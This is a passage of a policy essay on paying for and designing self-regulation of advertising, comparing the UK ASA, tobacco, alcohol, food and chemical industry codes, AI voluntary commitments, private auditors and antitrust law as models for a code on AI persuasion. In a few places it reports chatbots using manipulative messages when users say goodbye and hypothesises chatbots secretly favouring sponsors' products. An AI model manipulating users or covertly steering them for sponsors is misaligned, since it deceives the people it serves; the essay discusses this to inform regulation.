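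The ASA spent £12.7 million in 2025 and lost £76,000. The loss was small, but costs grew by 10% while levy income grew by only 5%. Other income doubled and filled most of the gap, and more than £1 million of it came from digital platforms through the European Advertising Standards Alliance. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, wrote in the latest ASA and CAP annual report that the industry was uniting in 2026 to solve the problem, and that the platforms could not take their stake in self-regulation for granted.

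Asbof has since set up a taskforce to design a new model. The ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce* reports that Google and Meta are paying extra in the meantime to keep the system stable. Woodford, who runs the Advertising Association, wants an index-linked arrangement that lasts ten years. The ASA supports a proposal for the big platforms to charge the levy to their direct advertisers. ISBA, the advertisers' trade association, described a long-term solution as "within reach" in *Supporting the ASA* (2026), its notice for an October event, but nobody appears to have announced one by early December.

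The levy keeps contributors anonymous, but Google and Meta are publicly known to be providing interim money that helps keep the ASA solvent while it negotiates new obligations for them. There is no evidence that this has influenced the ASA, but a regulator should not have to depend on the goodwill of two companies it deals with every week.

A body that regulated AI developers could never keep the large developers' payments anonymous, because there are too few of them. It would need a fixed formula for contributions, a contract lasting several years and a separate organisation to collect the money. Guy Parker has suggested that the biggest AI companies will probably have to join the British funding talks, according to Lewis Silkin's *What We Learned From The ASA's Guy Parker In Our GALA Keynote* (2026).

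A levy on advertising would not raise much from AI developers yet. ChatGPT's advertising business was earning $1 billion a year by August, so a 0.1% levy would raise $1 million worldwide, a small fraction of what the ASA spends in one country. Companion apps that carry no advertisements would pay nothing, although someone would still have to test how they respond when users say goodbye. A levy on all revenue would be fairer and raise much more. At the same rate, a developer with a turnover of £10 billion would pay £10 million, equal to most of the ASA's annual budget.

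### What the platforms promise

The obligations under negotiation are the Intermediary and Platform Principles, which set out how companies that sell or distribute online advertising should help the ASA. Ten companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon Ads, TikTok and X, tried out six principles for a year from June 2022. The table combines the text of the ASA's *Intermediary and Platform Principles* with the results in its *Intermediary and Platform Principles Pilot*.

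| What the companies promised | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Tell advertisers prominently that UK advertisements must follow the CAP Code | Some companies did not link to the code |
| Require compliance in their policies and contracts | Some referred only to "all local laws and regulations" |
| Help the ASA make itself better known | Companies gave advertising credits and space worth more than £250,000 |
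| Tell advertisers about tools for keeping age-restricted advertisements away from children | All ten did so |
| Remove an advertisement on notice from CAP if the advertiser will not correct it | Three companies received a notice, and nothing remained online for long |
| Answer reasonable requests for information about advertisers | The ASA sent more than 30 requests, to three companies |

The ASA judged that at least nine of the ten companies had wholly or mainly kept each promise that applied to all of them. But the promises are modest. A platform promises to tell advertisers how to avoid reaching children, for instance, but not that children will see fewer gambling advertisements. The companies supplied most of the evidence, and the ASA published only combined results, so no company risked public criticism for doing badly.

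The principles also cover only paid advertisements that automated systems distribute, which leaves out scams, influencers' posts and unpaid marketing. During the pilot, CAP had just under 500 advertisements removed within that scope and more than 12,000 outside it. The platforms cooperated with many of the removals outside the scope, but the principles don't commit them to do so, which would matter if they became less willing.

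According to the Taskforce's progress report, the full version was expected to launch from summer 2026, with public reporting and a settled source of funding. In June, RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026) noted that the ASA had not yet set out the final obligations. Minutes of a July meeting of the Online Advertising Taskforce (2026) record a series of workshops but no launch.

The government no longer relies on companies' promises to deal with scam advertisements. In July 2026 Ofcom proposed nearly 40 measures against fraudulent advertisements, and the largest social media and search companies will have a legal duty to tackle these advertisements once the code is in force, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026).

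If OpenAI signed the existing principles, very little would change. It would have to remove a sponsor's misleading advertisement when CAP asked, but none of the six principles covers what ChatGPT writes in its answers.

### The cigarette code of 1964

Self-regulation is under more strain when a rule restricts what members most want to do. Mattress companies can accept a rule against false claims about back pain because they can still sell mattresses. AI companies may find limits on persuasion harder to accept, since paid recommendations and long conversations may become important sources of income.

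American cigarette companies faced such a rule in 1964. The Surgeon General had just concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and the FTC wanted health warnings in advertisements. Within a month of the FTC's hearings, the companies announced a voluntary code. The code banned advertising aimed at people under 21 and positive claims about health. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to run it and let him fine offenders up to $100,000, according to EBSCO. On paper, that was a tougher sanction than any the ASA has today.

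The limits proved hard to interpret and enforce. In 1967 the FTC told Congress that teenagers were still constantly exposed to advertising that associated smoking with popularity and attractiveness. The industry pointed to the code and its penalties, but does not appear to have published a compliance rate. Both sides could be right about the facts, because the rule depended on whom an advertisement was aimed at. A commercial aimed at adults could comply with the code and still appeal to teenagers. A rule against chatbots "designed" to make users dependent would have the same loophole, because a chatbot could have that effect without being designed to.

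The code may still have served its purpose. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets but barred the FTC for several years from requiring one in advertisements. Cigarette commercials stayed on American television and radio until January 1971, when a law banned them.

Internal documents show that tobacco companies later used codes to delay legislation elsewhere. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 letter proposing a code that would clarify "all marketing freedoms not already proscribed" and demonstrate responsibility to the government. In India, the tobacco industry's trade body promoted its own code shortly before the Health Ministry introduced legislation in 1994. The trade body rejected a stricter proposal from India's advertising self-regulator, which would have banned celebrity testimonials and models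 holding cigarettes, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*.

### Alcohol and the 30% rule

From 2003 the American alcohol industry's codes barred advertising where more than 30% of the audience was under 21, the legal drinking age. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, a study published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, examined alcohol advertisements on national programmes popular with young people in 25 large television markets in 2010. Almost a quarter of the advertisements had local audiences above the 30% limit for under-21s.

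The companies' own data showed much higher compliance. The FTC ordered the big producers to hand over their placement figures for part of 2011 and reported in 2014 that about 93% of advertisements across all the measured media had met the standard.

The figures differ mainly because they have different denominators. The FTC's figure included all the advertisements shown to overwhelmingly adult audiences, where a breach was hardly possible, while the CDC study looked where breaches were most likely. Audiences in a particular city can also be younger than the national figures suggest. Neither figure is wrong, but only the CDC's is much use to a parent who wants to know about the programmes teenagers watch.

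The rule was also weak. The industry later lowered the limit from 30% to 28.4%, roughly the share of Americans who are under 21, so an advertiser can use any programme whose audience is no younger than the country as a whole. The CDC study estimated that removing every advertisement above the 30% limit, without replacing it, would have cut young people's exposure on these programmes by a third, and that a 15% limit would have cut it by 54%.

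Jonathan Noel, Thomas Babor and Katherine Robaina reviewed 96 studies from several countries in *Industry Self-Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (2017). Every study that examined the content of the advertising found material that could harm young people. They also found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had grown over time even as compliance with the audience limits improved. In a companion review, Noel and Babor were equally critical of how the industry handled complaints. Judging whether an advertisement appeals to teenagers is partly subjective, and an industry panel would probably have cleared some of what the researchers condemned. But this subjectivity can't explain the rise in exposure, which researchers measured from audience data.

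More recently, *Harmful Marketing* (2025) argued that companies often disregard the American codes because nobody independent monitors or enforces them. This slightly overstates the problem, since the FTC has reviewed the codes several times, though years apart. The ASA's finding that 96% of British alcohol advertisements appeared to comply suggests that an alcohol code can work better when a standing body checks it, although the ASA was testing different rules.

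### Pledges on food advertising to children

In 2006, large American food companies began promising to advertise only healthier products to children under 12, or not to advertise to them at all. The programme that runs the pledges, now part of BBB National Programs, has regularly reported excellent compliance. But *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2015), by Dale Kunkel and colleagues, found that about 80% of the foods advertised on children's television in 2013 were in the least healthy category, no real improvement on 2007, before most of the pledges took effect.

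The companies measured themselves against nutrition standards they had chosen, while Kunkel and colleagues used a government scheme, so a sweetened cereal could meet the companies' standards and fail the government's. The pledges also applied only to programmes with a large share of young children in the audience, and some companies had made no pledge. The industry introduced stricter common standards at the end of 2013, so the study may understate what self-regulation achieved later.

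Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein found the same pattern across several countries in a 2013 review. Industry-sponsored reports found very high adherence to the codes, while independent studies found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food.

Britain eventually passed a law that, since January 2026, has barred companies with at least 250 employees from advertising identifiable "less healthy" products on television between 5:30am and 9pm, or in paid online advertisements at any time. The ASA applies these rules day to day, and Ofcom pays it for the work. Companies can still advertise a brand if the advertisement does not show an identifiable less healthy product.

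A code for AI developers could produce the same two sets of figures. A developer might report that it had labelled 100% of its paid recommendations, while an outside study found that its chatbot favoured sponsors' products in unlabelled answers about the sponsors' rivals. To prevent this, the code would have to specify the outcome to measure, such as how often users end up with a sponsor's product, and let someone other than the developers choose the sample.

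### The case for letting an industry regulate itself

Legislation also has serious faults, as the food law shows. After Parliament passed it, legal advice showed that it did not clearly exempt brand advertising, although successive governments had intended it to. CAP had to consult on its guidance again, ministers had to amend the law, and the start date was delayed until 2026. A committee that writes its own code can correct a badly worded rule in months. It can also draw on people who know the business, which would be valuable for AI because few officials could explain how a developer might train a model to favour a brand.

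The most detailed comparison of self-regulation with government regulation is Deloitte Access Economics' *Assessing the benefits of a self-regulatory advertising complaints handling system* (2017). It set Australia's Advertising Standards Bureau, which judges complaints about taste and community standards, against a hypothetical government regulator doing the same job. Deloitte concluded that self-regulation was cheaper, faster and quicker to adapt, and about equal on compliance and public satisfaction. The Bureau supplied much of the data, and ICAS, the international association of self-regulatory bodies, distributes the study.

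The evidence on speed is fairly good. The Bureau resolved 99.8% of cases within 84 days, while a roughly comparable government regulator took up to six months to complete 97% of its cases. But the two handled different kinds of complaint, and deciding whether an ad is offensive takes less time than checking a clinical trial.

The evidence that the Bureau costs less than a government regulator would is weak. Deloitte estimated that the government would spend A$1.42 million a year on salaries, compared with the Bureau's A$1.02 million. But it also accepted that an existing government agency might save most of the Bureau's A$800,000 in other costs, because it already had offices. With that saving, the government would spend roughly A$1.5 million and the Bureau A$1.9 million, making the government cheaper. Deloitte argued that writing and updating legislation would cost more, but did not estimate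 how much more.

Deloitte had no compliance figures for a government regulator and assumed that it would do well. Advertisers complied with the Bureau's decisions 92% of the time on average from 2008 to 2016, although the rate fell from 100% to 84% over those years. One advertiser was responsible for 11 of the 18 failures in 2016. The Bureau had a good record with ordinary companies but not with a company that refused to comply, as one would expect from most of the ASA's and NAD's experience.

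Deloitte deliberately did not assess whether the codes were adequate, so its study supports letting an industry body handle complaints but gives no reason to let the industry write the rules. In Britain, the food law now combines legislated rules with industry enforcement, and a similar combination might suit AI.

### When industry codes change behaviour

The best-known test of self-regulation comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association required members to accept the programme's environmental and safety principles, but in the early years nobody outside checked whether members followed them, and the association did not punish those that failed to.

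In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's programme with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than non-members to begin with and improved more slowly. The programme seems to have let polluters gain a reputation for responsibility with little effort. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later accounted for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, and estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The size of that estimate depends on their statistical method, but neither study supports the view that signing a set of principles is enough.

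*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of enforcement. A regulator starts with persuasion, which resolves most cases, and moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking a licence if a company keeps resisting. When the company reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures. Persuasion works partly because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. The ASA's sanctions follow this pattern, but the most severe ones depend on underfunded Trading Standards officers.

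Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. This would fit AI developers unusually well, since some already publish detailed rules on manipulation. An agency could enforce the rules OpenAI or Anthropic had already written instead of drafting better ones itself. Developers might publish weaker rules once breaking them had consequences, so the agency would need the power to reject them.

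This research and the advertising record suggest four conditions for an effective code: a credible threat of law, sanctions, outside measurement, and members who benefit from each other's compliance. AI developers meet these conditions unevenly.

The British advertising industry introduced its levy after Shirley Williams, the minister for consumer protection, told it in 1974 to strengthen its system of self-regulation or face legislation. AI developers also face a strong threat of legislation, but most of the political pressure on them concerns hacking, weapons and loss of control. The threat is weak for everyday persuasion, which the EU's ban on manipulation would rarely cover.

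No industry body can currently punish an AI developer for how its chatbot persuades people, and developers have shown no sign of wanting to create one that could.

Outside researchers have caught chatbots using manipulative messages when users say goodbye, but they cannot reliably measure hidden steering without records of payments and training. Outside measurement is the easiest condition to improve, because developers already hold those records.

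Companies have a reason to support a common code when they benefit from each other's compliance. Chemical companies had this incentive after Bhopal, when one company's accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. A scandal over secret payments involving one chatbot could similarly make people distrust the others. But developers also compete on trust. Anthropic promotes Claude as free of advertising, and that promise would be less valuable if a common code let its rivals claim to be equally trustworthy. Companion app makers have even less in common with the big developers, and the worst of them would probably never join.

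### What AI companies have done with voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. The commitments had no adjudicator and no penalties for companies that broke them.

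In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its models well but didn't say how would score poorly. Secrecy is easier to justify for security measures than for most other promises. But the low scores also reflect a fault in the commitments, which did not require companies to show how they had kept them. The ASA's platform pilot was better in this respect because it required every participant to submit evidence.

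The leading developers' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes technical reports and helps members share information about severe risks. It does not hear complaints from the public or rule on its members' conduct, so it is more like the trade associations in CAP than like the ASA.

In 2025, Meta refused to sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legal duties behind the code still apply to both companies.

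### Paying a private verifier

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that the government set the outcomes AI developers must achieve and require each developer to hire a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated.

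A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage if an approved private organisation certified them. That incentive might lead developers to accept checks on dangerous capabilities, but it would give them little reason to accept checks on persuasion, because people rarely sue over a bad product recommendation.

Specialist verifiers could examine a model's training, which the ASA's staff could not easily do. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had the regulator assign auditors to some factories at random,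 pay those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about manipulation, so the reform might work less well for AI, but it would still be cheap to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a central fund, as British advertisers do. The body running the code could then assign the auditors and pay them from the fund, so that developers would not choose their own.

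### Could a joint code break antitrust law?

A code is an agreement among competitors, and such agreements draw antitrust scrutiny. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

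The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed to restrict output, which is quite different from supporting the same policy in public. If the companies signed a code on persuasion, an agreement would be easy to prove, and the dispute would be about whether the code's rules harmed competition.

The US Supreme Court has ruled on several industry codes. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), it ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), it struck down an ethical rule against competitive bidding and rejected the engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public. But in *California Dental Association* (1999), it declined to condemn a professional code's limits on advertising without a fuller analysis, because the limits might protect patients from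 misleading claims.

These cases suggest that a rule requiring developers to disclose paid recommendations would be fairly safe, since it gives customers better information. A joint ban on taking commissions would be riskier. A court might see it as an agreement among competitors to give up a way of competing, especially if it hurt a small developer that depended on commissions. An agreement among shoe companies to stop paying a developer that broke the code would be riskier still, because it would look like the dress designers' boycott.

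An exemption from antitrust law would remove the uncertainty, but it could protect developers that used safety meetings to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, which might be expected to favour an exemption. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it currently intends to challenge it, so developers could submit a draft code before signing it.

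They could also reduce the risk through the code's design. Membership should be open to any developer on the same terms, and an independent council should decide cases without sharing one member's commission rates with another. Each sponsor should decide for itself whether to stop paying an offender. A ban on commissions would be safest as a law, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.
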